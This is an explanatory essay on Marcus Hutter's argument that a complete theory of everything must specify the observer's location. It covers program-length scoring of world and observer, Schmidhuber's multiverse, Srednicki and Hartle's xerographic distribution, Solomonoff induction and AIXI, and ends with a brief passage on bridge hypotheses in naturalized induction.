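# Hutter's observer localization problem: why a complete theory of everything must say where the observer is

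## Why a theory that contains everything can predict nothing

A theory of everything usually means a single theory from which every physical phenomenon follows. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2010) argued that a theory can meet this description and still be useless to anyone living in the world it describes, because it omits where the observer is in that world. He calls this missing information observer localization.

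His starkest example needs nothing but counting. Write the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110 and so on) and join them into one string:

110111001011101111000…

This string, the whole numbers written in binary one after another, contains every finite pattern of 0s and 1s. Any pattern with a 1 added in front is the binary form of some whole number, so it appears when the string reaches that number. If someone coded the whole history of our universe, from the big bang to a final collapse, as a finite file, the string would contain that file too. Hutter calls the string the All-a-Carte universe. By the usual standard it is a perfect theory of everything, since a few lines of code generate it and it contains an exact record of everything that happens.

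The string of all binary numbers written in order predicts nothing. It contains tomorrow's sunrise, but also every way for the sun to fail to rise. Knowing the past doesn't help, because any record of what you have seen so far occurs both with a 0 after it and with a 1 after it. These continuations are equally common, since all patterns of a given length have the same long-run frequency. Knowing your position in the string would help. Hutter notes that if you knew you were at the centre of the stretch 001011011, you could predict seeing 0010 to your left and 1011 to your right. But specifying your position takes as much information as writing out the universe found there. The binary numbers with fewer than n digits fill roughly n × 2^(n−1) places in the string, so the starting place of a long n-digit number is itself a number of slightly more than n digits. A compact rule that generated the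 record would allow a shorter description, but that rule would be an ordinary physical theory, and the string doesn't supply it.

Hutter, then at the Australian National University, posted the argument as a preprint in December 2009 and last revised it in October 2010. The journal *Algorithms* published it on 29 September 2010 in *Algorithmic Complexity in Physics & Embedded Artificial Intelligences*, a special issue commemorating Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic probability theory, who had died the previous December. Hutter (2011), *Observer localization in multiverse theories*, is a shorter, eight-page version in the proceedings of a February 2010 conference in Singapore for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's eightieth birthday. In its abstract, Hutter calls theories that go too far "theories of nothing". He reused the abstract for a talk, *Observer Localization in Multiverse Theories*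 (2018).

### Theories as programs

For Hutter, a theory is any model that describes observations more compactly than the raw data do. Newton's equations, for example, predict the planets' positions at every later moment from their positions and velocities at one moment, so a page of physics replaces an endless table of positions. One can write such a theory as a computer program. A theory of everything is then a program that prints the complete history of a universe or multiverse as a string of bits.

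Computer scientists define "program" precisely using a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it, and this can be far smaller than the length of the string. In *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996), the physicist Max Tegmark notes that a billion random bits have a complexity of about a billion bits, while a billion zeros have very little. These figures depend somewhat on the machine, much as the length of a text depends on its language. But any universal machine can imitate any other if a fixed translating program is added before the input, so changing the machine changes a string's complexity by at most a constant. Algorithmic information theory therefore proves only theorems that hold for every universal machine, as *Realism about the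 external world* (2026) points out.

Hutter treats Ockham's razor, the advice to choose the simpler of two otherwise equally good theories, as a preference for the shorter program. He needs a rule like this because past success alone cannot settle the choice. Every theory has a rival that agrees with it up to some date and differs afterwards. The rival is typically longer because it needs extra code to specify the date and the change. Hutter guesses that about ten pages of code, some 20,000 bytes, would simulate a universe that obeys the standard model of particle physics plus gravity, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth of that length.

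The program for the All-a-Carte universe is shorter than any program physicists are likely to write, so applying Ockham's razor to the world program alone means choosing a theory that predicts nothing. Hutter therefore counts the length of the program that locates the observer as well as that of the world program.

### The ladder of models

A row of binary numbers is obviously not physics, but Hutter takes it seriously because it is the last in a series of theories that begins with widely accepted ones, and it is hard to say which step in the series is wrong.

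A small child's model of the world puts the child at the centre, at coordinates (0,0,0). The geocentric model moves the origin to the centre of the Earth. Ptolemy's version predicted the motions in the sky well for its time, though it needed epicycles and many fitted parameters, and it has room for all the other people. But it also raises the question of why I am this person and not another, which the child never had to ask. Hutter says that the larger picture "dis-answers" this question. Copernicus's heliocentric model was much simpler than Ptolemy's, although at first no more accurate, and Kepler's refinements eventually outperformed every geocentric model. However, it places humanity on one planet out of eight without explaining why this one. Later astronomers made the Sun one star among billions and the Milky Way one galaxy among billions, and it is generally agreed that the question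 of why we live near this particular star has no answer.

The standard model of particle physics covers all known phenomena except gravity without enlarging the world, so it adds no question about where we are in it. It leaves about twenty numbers, mostly masses and coupling strengths, that physicists have to measure. String theory, a candidate for uniting the standard model with gravity, has essentially no such free numbers. But it seems to allow many solutions, which differ in how the extra dimensions of space curl up (their "compactification"), and it reduces to the standard model only after someone specifies the right one. String theory therefore replaces the unexplained numbers with an unexplained choice of solution. Hutter concludes that without that choice, string theory is in some respects less powerful than the standard model.

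Inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the early universe, explains why the universe looks so homogeneous. It also implies that the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, and other regions may have different properties, which raises the question of which region we occupy. In multiverse theories, the same question arises about entire universes. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed that every black hole produces a new universe with different properties. This explains why a universe like ours exists, but it explains universes unlike ours equally well, so it predicts little about what we will measure. Specifying which universe we live in restores the predictive power, because it fixes the values that vary between universes. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each possible outcome of a measurement occurs in its own branch, leaving open which branch we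 are in.

Hutter sees the same reasoning behind these proposals. If a theory leaves something unexplained, its defenders postulate a universe for every possible version of it and say that we happen to live in one of them. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to the universal multiverse, the collection of all computable universes. If our universe is computable, the collection includes it, and the theory has nothing left to explain about our laws or constants except which of the countless programs produces what we see.

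The last two steps make the theory simpler but the observer harder to locate. An infinite sequence of fair coin tosses contains every finite pattern, including the film of our universe. Hutter likens this to the idea, associated with Ludwig Boltzmann, that a large enough random universe will by chance contain orderly regions that resemble our universe or a brain. The All-a-Carte universe also contains every finite pattern, but a deterministic rule generates it, so it doesn't depend on true randomness, which some people doubt exists.

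For most of this history, the gain in accuracy clearly justified having to specify the observer's location. Kepler's model, for example, only requires us to add "third planet." Multiverse theories are harder to justify this way, because the missing location now contains physical information that a smaller theory would have included. In the All-a-Carte universe, it contains all of that information. Hutter does not attribute the problem to multiverses as such, because one can equally read the row of numbers as a single enormous universe in which everything happens somewhere. The string "constitutes a perfect map" of that universe, but the map is useless to a reader who does not know where to look.

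### The sanity critical point

Hutter calls the universal multiverse the "sanity critical point" in this series. He does not formally define the phrase, but his comparison of the models shows why he places it there. The standard model requires some twenty additional numbers before it can be used, and string theory requires a compactification. The All-a-Carte universe requires a transcript of the entire universe. The universal multiverse lies between these cases because it requires a program for our universe, which is a conventional theory of everything, so finding our place in the multiverse is exactly as hard as doing physics.

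The universal multiverse predicts nothing on its own, but with a good physical theory attached it predicts whatever that theory predicts. The combined description is longer than the physical theory only by the fixed length of the code that runs all programs. Hutter concludes that the universal multiverse is nearly as good as whatever theory physicists come up with, and never better on length. This conclusion depends on counting the attached theory as part of the description. People who leave it out can reasonably find the universal multiverse either profound or empty. Hutter remarks that respectable researchers have both embraced and dismissed nearly every model on the list.

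### Schmidhuber's multiverse and its observers

Schmidhuber proposed the universal multiverse before Hutter did. His 1997 paper, *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible program on one big computer by a method called dovetailing. The machine gives every second step to the first program, every second of the remaining steps to the second program, and so on, so that each program eventually gets as many steps as it needs even though some never halt. The code for this schedule is very short. Code for one arbitrarily chosen universe is usually much longer, because there are far fewer short programs than long histories, so most histories have no short program. Tegmark had observed a year earlier that something similar holds in quantum mechanics, where the ensemble of all branches of the universe's wave function may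 be easy to describe, while a single branch, which is all that any observer sees, takes a huge amount of information.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber also asked "In which universe am I?" and answered with Bayes' rule. Let h(x) = 1 if universe x contains you and 0 if it does not. Among the universes with h(x) = 1, the probability that yours is x is proportional to x's prior probability. But h records only whether a universe contains you, not where or how many times, so the answer doesn't give your position inside the universe. *Why Occam's Razor*, from the same year, went further by treating an observer as a computable function that reads an infinite bit string and measuring the simplicity of a universe relative to that observer. Hutter credits Schmidhuber with discussing observers informally and claims two additions: a formal separation of the observer's experience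 from the objective world, and the requirement to locate the observer within a universe as well as among universes.

### The same gap in cosmology

The physicists Srednicki and Hartle (2009) found the problem by another route in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, apparently independently, since their paper and Hutter's do not cite each other. In a large enough universe, everything humanity knows, down to the last experimental record, probably exists in many exact copies at different places. A physical theory gives what they call third-person probabilities, which concern what the universe contains, but testing the theory requires first-person probabilities, which concern what we will see. The theory cannot give these by itself because it does not determine which copy is "us". Srednicki and Hartle therefore add a "xerographic distribution" ξ, which assigns each copy a probability of being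 us, and hold that observation tests the pair (T, ξ), never the theory T by itself.

In their toy model, the strength of the evidence for a theory depends on what we assume about which observers we are. A universe has N cycles, each either red or blue, and in each cycle observers exist with probability p. One theory makes all the cycles red, and a rival makes only some of them red. We see red. The third-person probability that someone sees red is 1 − (1 − p)^R, where R is the number of red cycles. With a thousand cycles, a hundred of them red on the rival theory, and p = 0.1, this probability exceeds 0.9999 for both theories, so our observation barely distinguishes them. If we assume instead that we are equally likely to be any of the observers who exist, the observation favours the all-red theory by N/R, a factor of ten. If we assume that we are typical only of the observers who see red,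 this factor disappears.

Physicists and philosophers still disagree about how to choose the distribution ξ. Srednicki and Hartle treat it as another hypothesis to test against the data. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) replies that the assumption of typicality cannot be tested empirically. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) keep the distinction between first-person and third-person probabilities but defend a single rule, which gives equal weight to every observer, at every instant, who shares one's beliefs about oneself and one's surroundings. They argue that, if the theory is correct, this rule maximizes the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. None of these positions removes the need for the extra ingredient. Equal weights also fail to yield useful predictions in the All-a-Carte universe,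 where they give even odds on every next bit.

### Neither quantum measurement nor the anthropic principle

In physics, "the observer" usually suggests quantum mechanics, where on some accounts an observation collapses the wave function. Hutter sets this role aside as specific to one theory, though he allows that some deeper connection may exist. His model observer is a video camera, and the row of binary numbers involves no quantum mechanics. In *The Xerographic Distribution*, Srednicki and Hartle (2010) show that the problem also arises in a deterministic classical universe. Its equations and initial condition determine what happens to every copy of our data, but if the copies have different futures, we still cannot say what we will see next.

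Hutter also denies that he is relying on the anthropic principle, the idea that our universe is as it is because otherwise we would not be here to observe it. He considers its current use vague, if not unscientific. The principle rules out worlds without observers, but that would not make the All-a-Carte universe predictive. Even among the stretches of the string that contain a living person with exactly your memories, what comes next varies in every possible way. Predicting what that person will observe requires their position in the string, which cannot be determined from the fact that observers must exist.

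## Scoring a universe together with the observer's place in it

Hutter calls a theory of everything complete if it includes the observer's location. Informally, it specifies the world's initial conditions, the law by which the world changes, the observer's location, any random noise, and the observer's ability to perceive. Formally, it is a pair of programs, q for the world and s for the observer.

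A universal Turing machine first runs q and prints a string u, the complete history of the world. The machine then runs s, with u as an extra input, and prints a second string o, the observer's experience:

UTM(q) = u

UTM(s, u) = o

Program s specifies where the observer is, which way it faces and what it can detect. Hutter's model observer is a video camera, fixed to the Earth or mounted on a robot, and o is the file it records. Electrons and quasars appear in this file only indirectly, through pictures of instruments that respond to them. The formalism assumes that all experience takes the form of a single string of bits that grows with time. For a person, the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves could take the place of the camera's file. People forget, so Hutter suggests recording those signals from birth and letting the person consult the record. He chose this minimal picture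 of experience because it leaves little to dispute, since one only has to be able to tell whether two finite strings are the same.

The selection rule compares the output of each pair with the t bits that the observer has recorded so far. Discard every pair that gets even one of these bits wrong. Among the rest, choose the pair with the smallest total

Length(q) + Length(s).

The chosen pair then keeps running past bit t, and whatever it prints next is the forecast. Hutter uses an assumption about random location to settle the separate question of why anyone should trust a short pair's forecasts.

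### An address of 111 bits

In an ordinary universe the observer's address is short. Hutter estimates its length by numbering the stars in order of formation, which a program that simulates the universe determines, and referring to the Sun by its place in the list. There are about 10^11 galaxies with about 10^11 stars each. Stars last about 5 billion years on average and the universe is 14 billion years old, so about three times that many stars have existed in all, or 3 × 10^22. Picking out one of them takes log2(3 × 10^22), or about 75 bits. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person out of 7 billion takes another 33.

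The observer's address takes 111 bits in total, about as much as fourteen characters of plain text. Large errors in the astronomical estimates would hardly change this, since a thousand times as many stars would add only ten bits. Hutter guessed that the standard model plus gravity would take 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), or perhaps 16,000 bits in its shortest version. The address adds less than one per cent even to the smaller figure. Ever larger universes need longer addresses, but Hutter considers the extra length tiny beside the gain in predictive power.

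### Addresses in the largest worlds

In the All-a-Carte universe, by contrast, the world program is tiny, but the address is as long as the record it points to. No numbering scheme can give every n-bit record a shorter address, because there are 2^n such records and fewer than 2^n addresses shorter than n bits. The theory therefore has the longest total length in Hutter's ranking, even though its world program is the shortest.

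Taken literally, though, the rule allows a way around this, because s can be any program. It could contain a complete physical theory, compute our universe from it, and never read the row of numbers. The total would then exceed the length of the physical theory by only a constant. Hutter does not discuss this case, but it follows from his definitions. The rule therefore doesn't prevent anyone from adding an unused world to a working theory, but it counts the length of both, so the unused world only makes the total longer.

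For the universal multiverse, Hutter makes this kind of construction explicit. Arrange the outputs of all programs in a table, with one row for each program and one column for each bit. A short program m can print the whole table as a single string by sweeping through it diagonal by diagonal, so that every bit of every row has a definite place. Now take any ordinary complete theory (q, s). Build a new observer program by joining q and s to a fixed routine r, which uses q to find the right row, collects its scattered bits and passes them to s. The output is the same o as before, and the lengths are

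Length(m) + Length(rqs) = Length(q) + Length(s) + constant.

The constant covers m and r, which stay the same whatever q and s are. Some programs never print certain bits in their rows. If s needs one of the missing bits to reproduce the past record, the pair fails the test like any other wrong theory.

This calculation qualifies Schmidhuber's observation that computing all universes takes less information than computing one. The world program is shorter, but predicting what a particular observer will see requires putting the omitted information into the observer program.

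### Trading one program against the other

Sometimes a longer observer program is worth having. Hutter considers all the astronomical tables available in 1600 as the data. The tables give positions as seen from the Earth, so a geocentric world program q_G describes them almost directly and its observer program s_G is simple. A heliocentric program q_H gives positions around the Sun, so s_H must include a change of coordinates. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric model would win exactly when

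Length(q_G) − Length(q_H) > Length(s_H) − Length(s_G),

that is, when the simplification of the world outweighs the added work of describing the view from the Earth.

Real theories make errors, and an astronomical theory doesn't predict most of what a camera records, such as the positions of cars. Hutter handles both problems by adding a table b of every bit that the theory omits or gets wrong, so the total becomes Length(q) + Length(b) + Length(s). When two theories are compared, bits that neither predicts add the same amount to both totals and don't affect the comparison.

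Suppose the tables contain 10,000 positions and the heliocentric model gets two more binary digits right in each. The geocentric model then needs an extra 20,000 bits of corrections, which is more than enough to justify an elaborate change of coordinates. Accuracy and simplicity are both measured in bits here, whereas historians of astronomy usually weigh them by judgement.

### Chance and branches

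Quantum physics predicts probabilities, so its equations alone don't reproduce the record of what happened. For such theories Hutter replaces the world program with a probability distribution Q(u) over possible worlds, and the observer program with S(o|u), the probability of observing o in world u. Together they give the observed record a probability P(o), the sum of S(o|u)Q(u) over all worlds u. By a standard result of information theory, one can encode a record of probability P(o) in about |log2 P(o)| bits. The score becomes

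Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log2 P(o)|,

where Length(Q) and Length(S) are the lengths of programs that compute the two distributions.

Hutter illustrates the formula with a string that begins 1100100100001111. One theory is that the string comes from tosses of a fair coin. This theory is very short, but it gives any string of t digits the probability 2^(−t), so the last term is t bits. Another theory, which is correct, is that the string is the binary expansion of π. Its program is somewhat longer, but the last term is zero. If the π program is 500 bits longer than the coin program, the coin theory scores better until the string reaches 500 digits, and the π theory scores better after that. The rule can therefore rank a false theory above the true one when data are scarce.

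The same formula can be used to compare one-world theories, in which a quantum measurement has a single outcome, with many-worlds theories. Hutter does not make this comparison, but most of it follows from his score. Tegmark describes an experimenter who measures the spins of n silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down, and writes 1 for up and 0 for down. In a one-world theory, each sequence of results has probability 2^(−n), so the last term of the score is n bits. A many-worlds theory generates all 2^n sequences deterministically and has no such term, but its observer program must specify the branch in which the experimenter has these particular results, which takes n bits.

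When the outcomes are not equally likely, the one-world and many-worlds theories do not automatically need the same number of bits. If each atom has a 90 per cent chance of spin up, a one-world theory needs about 47 bits to encode a typical record of 100 measurements, but a plain label for the branch still takes 100. The label shrinks to about 47 bits only if the observer program gives shorter labels to branches with higher quantum weight, using the same probabilities that the one-world theory uses to predict outcomes.

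The random outcomes favour neither theory, so the comparison depends only on the fixed code, which collapses the wave function in one theory and picks a branch out of it in the other. The theory with the shorter code scores better. Tegmark's conclusion that the universe may contain almost no information therefore applies only to the world program. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark, objected that only the information within a single branch is physically relevant. In the combined score, that information is in the observer program.

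### The choice of machine

The constant by which program lengths can differ between universal machines may be larger than a 111-bit address, so that figure is less exact than it sounds. *The Limits of Mathematics* gives a sense of scale by calculating overheads on an actual machine programmed in a version of LISP. Describing two objects together takes up to 56 bits more than describing them separately. One economical way of writing out an arbitrary string takes 441 bits beyond the string itself and a description of its length. These are elementary operations on a single machine, and a program that translates between two machines can be far longer.

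Russell Standish points out in *On Complexity and Emergence* that, for any two descriptions, which one is more complex depends on the choice of machine. The essay *On the Universal Distribution* imagines a machine designed so that its shortest programs predict that your desk is about to turn into an elephant. The machine's error is only finite, but the essay compares it to the delay of a three-month project that takes ten billion months, which is also finite.

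One repair would be to allow only "natural" machines, but nobody has managed to say which those are. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, called this the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. One attempt weighted universal machines by how easily they simulate one another and looked for a stable set of weights. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) reports that no such set exists. Requiring a short translation to and from some reference machine doesn't help either, since one must then choose the reference machine. Averaging over all universal machines also fails to avoid the choice. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that such averages yield exactly the same class of predictors as single machines, and the result still depends on how one weights the machines.

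The best defence of the rule is that its most important results don't depend on small differences. The All-a-Carte address, written out as a position, is as long as a record of the entire universe, while a physical theory may need 160,000 bits. Only a bizarre choice of machine would make the physical theory the longer of the two. When two theories give different probabilities to the data, the difference in |log2 P(o)| usually grows as observations accumulate, while the constant that depends on the choice of machine stays fixed.

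This defence fails for theories that predict equally well and differ only slightly in length. Hutter hoped to compare string theory and the standard model objectively in this way, since experiments cannot yet distinguish them. He expects the two programs to be about equally long, so the choice of machine could easily decide the result.

### Searching for the shortest pair

No algorithm can find the shortest pair in every case. Proving that a pair is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter pair. Some of these will run for a million years without printing the next bit, and no general method can determine whether they will ever print it.

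A reader's comment on *On the Universal Distribution* describes a way to search for the shortest program by finding successively shorter ones that reproduce the data. The procedure alternates between candidate programs, running each one step at a time, while adding new candidates and recording the shortest one that has reproduced the data so far. It eventually finds the shortest program, but in many cases nobody could know that it had, because a shorter candidate would still be running.

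In practice researchers use computable substitutes. Hutter's examples include Lempel–Ziv compression and the minimum description length method. But Young cites a 2018 thesis in which Tom Sterkenburg found that no computable approximation to the ideal predictor keeps any of its optimality guarantees.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a forecasting machine, but less so for judging physical theories, because physicists can compare the programs they have written. The length of each program is then an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible one, and a better programmer may lower it. A difference of 100,000 bits between two theories would probably remain after such improvements, but a difference of a few hundred might not.

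### What the address leaves out

Hutter's figure of 111 bits covers identifying a person but not describing what the person sees, because he leaves perception out of the calculation. The formal observer program, s, must do much more. If q prints the positions of particles, s must recognise stars, planets and people among them before it can number them. It must then find the camera's sensor and read its pixels in the right order. If the observer is a person, someone must also decide which physical events the bits of o stand for. *On the Universal Distribution* suggests chemical reactions in the retina or patterns of neural firing, without settling on either. Nobody knows how long this code would be, but it is hard to imagine that code for recognising human beings alone could fit in 111 bits, which is about fourteen characters.

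Hutter mentions that one could instead give the observer's coordinates in space and time. Specifying one cubic metre and one second within the history of the observable universe takes about 330 bits. With coordinates, s does not need to recognise stars and people, but it must still turn the contents of the cubic metre into a video file.

Much of the missing code cancels when one compares theories. Two theories about the same particles can use the same code for reading the camera, so it adds equally to both totals. It does not cancel if the theories have different basic ingredients. For example, a theory whose world program prints only a wave function might need a long observer program to recover anything like a camera. The formal rule already counts that length, so the omission affects the estimate of 111 bits but not the rule. The omission also means that nobody has yet calculated the full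 length of s for any realistic observer.

### Strings that mean the same

On the everything-list, an online forum for discussing theories in which all possible universes exist, Standish raised a different objection to Hutter's paper. He argued that an observer corresponds to all the bit strings that have the same meaning to them, not just to one.

Standish's example of such a class is *Romeo and Juliet*. Juliet says that her ears have not yet "drunk" a hundred words. If an actor says "heard" instead, most of the audience will not notice, so for them the two texts are the same play. Standish therefore measures complexity by the size of the class of equivalent descriptions. If 2^k of the strings with n bits mean the same to an observer, specifying the meaning takes n − k bits, instead of the n bits needed to specify one exact string. The exact pattern of static on an untuned television has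 nearly the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, but it is simple by Standish's measure because it means the same to a viewer as any other pattern of static. In *Why Occam's Razor*, he adds that observers need this tolerance of errors to recognise a lion quickly, whereas a single wrong bit in a Turing machine's input typically changes its output completely.

The objection succeeds against the strict form of Hutter's rule when the observer is human. A theory that got one speck of static wrong would fail the test, even though the person watching could never have noticed the error. A camera avoids the problem because its file is definite. Hutter allows people's observations to be uncertain or partly remembered, which suggests a repair. One can let o record only the distinctions that the observer makes, or add up the probabilities of all the strings that the observer would treat as the same.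 Theories can then be scored by the sum of two lengths, as before. The repair will often leave their ranking unchanged, since theories that treat the static as random noise all need the same number of bits to record it.

The repair requires specifying which strings count as the same, and Standish accepts that complexity then depends on who is interpreting the string. In Hutter's scheme, the specification would be part of s, so its length would count towards the total. Otherwise a theory could gain an unfair advantage from a very loose definition of sameness. In the extreme case, where all strings count as the same, every theory would fit the data.

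## From random location to Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Choosing the shortest pair of programs makes sense only if short theories tend to predict correctly. Hutter offers a proof that they do. He assumes that the universal multiverse is the true theory of everything and that our location in it is random, with one random draw picking our universe and a second picking our place inside it. He calls this the universal self-sampling assumption. If our universe is computable, nobody could refute the claim that the multiverse is the true theory, since the multiverse would contain our universe whatever it looked like. The draw covers every location, including those without observers, whereas the self-sampling assumption used in anthropic reasoning covers only observers.

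### Counting programs

There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all have equal probabilities that add up to 1. Hutter therefore starts with the programs of at most L bits, makes them equally likely, and lets L grow without limit.

The shortest program whose output begins with everything observed so far has some length l. The machine stops reading after that program's last bit, so adding bits to the end doesn't change what it prints. Within the limit of L bits, the collection therefore contains about 2^(L−l) padded copies of the shortest program. By a theorem of algorithmic information theory, the total number of programs with the right output is not much larger, because otherwise there would have to be one shorter than l bits.

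The same count works for any particular future. If the shortest program that prints the past record followed by a given continuation has l_n bits, about 2^(L−l_n) programs lead to that continuation. Its probability is the ratio of the two counts:

2^(L−l_n) / 2^(L−l) = 2^−(l_n−l)

L cancels out, and each extra bit that a continuation needs halves its probability.

Suppose the record so far is 01010101, and take some invented program lengths. The shortest program that continues the alternation has 10 bits, and the shortest one that breaks it at the next step has 13. With L = 20, the first program has room for up to 10 bits of padding, which gives 2,047 versions, counting the unpadded one. The second has room for up to 7 bits, which gives 255 versions. If no other programs matter, an observer placed at random has about eight chances in nine of seeing the pattern continue. Raising L to 30 multiplies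 both counts by about a thousand, so the odds stay at about eight to one. The formula gives 1 and 1/8 for the two continuations, which add up to more than 1 because the formula holds only up to a constant factor.

Hutter stresses that the draw does not favour short programs. If anything it favours long ones, since about half of all programs of at most L bits have exactly L bits. A short program still gets a higher probability than a long one because only the first few bits drawn have to match it, and the rest can be anything. The result also holds if one first picks a length and then a program of that length, provided that the probability of long lengths falls more slowly than exponentially.

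### The Solomonoff prior

As L grows, the share of programs that begin with a given l-bit program approaches 2^−l. This is also the probability that l tosses of a fair coin spell out that program. Drawing a universe at random therefore amounts to feeding coin tosses to a universal machine and seeing what it prints. The probability that the output begins with a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^−Length(p),

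where p runs over the programs that print x, possibly followed by more, and the sum leaves out any program that merely pads another. M is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. To predict the next bit after x, one divides M(x1), the probability of x followed by a 1, by M(x). *Algorithmic Information Theory* lists the ingredients as Ockham's razor, Bayes' rule, universal machines and a principle credited to Epicurus, that one should keep every explanation consistent with the data.

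*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a one-line proof of a strong guarantee for Solomonoff's method. M is equivalent to a weighted average of all the probability distributions that a computer can approximate from below. If the true distribution μ has weight w in this average, then M(x) is at least w × μ(x) for every x. Taking logarithms shows that encoding a record with M takes at most log2(1/w) more bits than encoding it with μ. If w is 2^−1000, the excess is at most 1,000 bits, however long the record is.

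### The shortest program and its rivals

Hutter concedes a weakness in the step from this prior to the shortest program. About 2^(L−l) programs agree with the shortest one, but "nearly" as many fit the same past and predict something totally different. Suppose the shortest consistent program has 10 bits and predicts a 1, while five 12-bit programs predict a 0. The shortest program has weight 4/4096, and the other five together have 5/4096. Anyone who follows the shortest program expects a 1, although a 0 is slightly more likely.

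According to Hutter, such cases seldom affect predictions in practice but can in theory. His remedy is to keep all consistent theories, following Epicurus's principle, and weight them by length. The proof therefore supports a weighted vote among theories better than it supports his own selection rule, which keeps only the shortest pair.

The proof also omits the observer. To simplify the count, Hutter sets s to the identity, so the observer sees the entire universe and has no location to specify. He assumes that both programs are chosen at random, but does the count only for q.

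Extending it is straightforward. If coin tosses produce both programs, the chance of getting a particular pair is

2^−Length(q) × 2^−Length(s) = 2^−(Length(q) + Length(s)),

so adding the two lengths, as the selection rule does, corresponds to multiplying two probabilities. The extension has a price, though. Drawing a program s at random is not the same as drawing a place at random. If every star is equally likely, the first star ever to form has the same chance as any other. If every program is equally likely, the first star has a much better chance, because "the first star" is a short description. The word "random" in the universal self-sampling assumption covers both readings, and only the draw over programs leads to the rule of adding lengths.

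### Does the draw already favour simplicity?

The draw is uniform over programs rather than histories. If every n-bit history were equally likely, the past would carry no information about the future, and all methods of prediction would do equally badly on average. Hutter makes this comparison in reply to the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. In his multiverse, the universal machine turns uniformly random programs into a distribution over histories that is far from uniform.

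The preference for simplicity therefore comes from the machine. If the machine only copied its input to its output, the same fair draw over inputs would produce no such preference. Hutter is right that the draw has no bias towards short files, but he still has to assume that universes come from programs, and that our chance of living in a universe depends on how many programs produce it. Someone who doubted Ockham's razor could reasonably doubt these assumptions too.

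In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) makes a similar objection to the argument that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors assign higher probabilities to more compressible data, and a theorem guarantees that their forecasts converge on the true probabilities in "essentially every case". Sterkenburg replies using a proof by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that these predictors are exactly the Bayesian averages over all effective processes, meaning those whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. One can define such an average without mentioning short programs, and any Bayesian average over a countable set of hypotheses converges on the truth if the truth is in the set. Sterkenburg concludes that "we got out what we put in", since the argument shows only that predictors which assume an effective world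 do well in an effective world.

This criticism concerns convergence, and Sterkenburg does not discuss Hutter's count of universes, but part of it applies there too. The 2026 chapter points out that the coin need not be fair. With a coin that lands 0 nine times in ten, a ten-bit program of all zeros has a probability of about 0.35, while an equally long program of all ones has a probability of one in ten billion. Yet, as Sterkenburg notes, biased and fair coins generate the same class of predictors once one allows for all suitable universal machines. Giving programs of equal length equal chances is therefore one of many ways to describe these predictors, which makes it harder to present equal chances as the natural state of ignorance.

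Hutter's theorem is best read as a conditional. It derives Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple theories, from a definite claim about our place in a multiverse. That claim is no easier to test than the razor itself.

### AIXI and the single stream

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions. In each cycle, AIXI acts and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. To choose an action, it considers every program that takes actions as input and prints percepts, discards those whose output doesn't match all past percepts, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−Length. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

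In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his paper on AIXI, Hutter says that every induction problem can be phrased as predicting the next item in a sequence. AIXI therefore predicts its own percepts and has no separate term for its place in the world. One of its programs might simulate a whole universe, find a particular robot in it and print what the robot's camera records. The code that finds the robot still lowers the program's weight, but nothing separates it from the code for the physics. AIXI itself is outside every world it considers. No computer can run AIXI, so none of its programs can contain an exact copy of it.

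### A movable line between world and observer

Hutter's pair (q, s) separates objective knowledge from subjective knowledge only loosely, so it improves on this less than it seems to. As the previous section showed, a physical theory can move into the observer program while adding only a fixed amount to the total program length. Conversely, a world program can run q, run s on the result, and print only the observer's experience, leaving an observer program that copies its input.

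The table compares the three arrangements. It uses Hutter's guess of 16,000 bits for physics, and invented figures of 5,000 bits for the observer program, 200 for the code that joins two programs, and 50 for a trivial program.

| Arrangement | World program q | Observer program s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics in q, location and perception in s | 16,000 | 5,000 | 21,000 |
| Everything in s | 50 | 21,200 | 21,250 |
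| Everything in q | 21,200 | 50 | 21,250 |

All three make the same predictions, and their totals differ by about one per cent. If q and s each need the same 400-bit arithmetic routine, a merged program may need it only once, which would reduce its total to 20,850 bits and make it the shortest. Total length therefore does not determine where the world stops and the observer starts, because the ranking depends on small constants that depend on the choice of machine.

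Near the end of his paper, Hutter writes that one might "try to argue" that a non-trivial q in the best pair is evidence for an objective reality. On the figures above, though, a few hundred bits of joining code could decide whether a non-trivial q wins. The length of the best theory can show that a stream of experience has a compact explanation, which may well involve stars and particles at some stage of the calculation. Whether those stars are computed in q or in s is mostly a matter of how the code is divided. The argument would be stronger with many observers. If a hundred cameras each needed their own observer program, putting the physics in q would avoid writing it a hundred times. But Hutter's rule scores one observer's record at a time, and he lists the existence of an objective world among his assumptions anyway.

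### Bridge hypotheses

AI safety researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to design a reasoner that treats its own computations as events in the physical world, a problem they call naturalized induction. Such a reasoner needs a bridge rule, which connects its picture of the world to its experience, for example by relating voltages in a circuit to a patch of red. A bridge hypothesis is a bridge rule that the reasoner can doubt and revise. The reasoner needs this ability because its designers may be wrong about how the hardware works, and damage or an upgrade may change the hardware.

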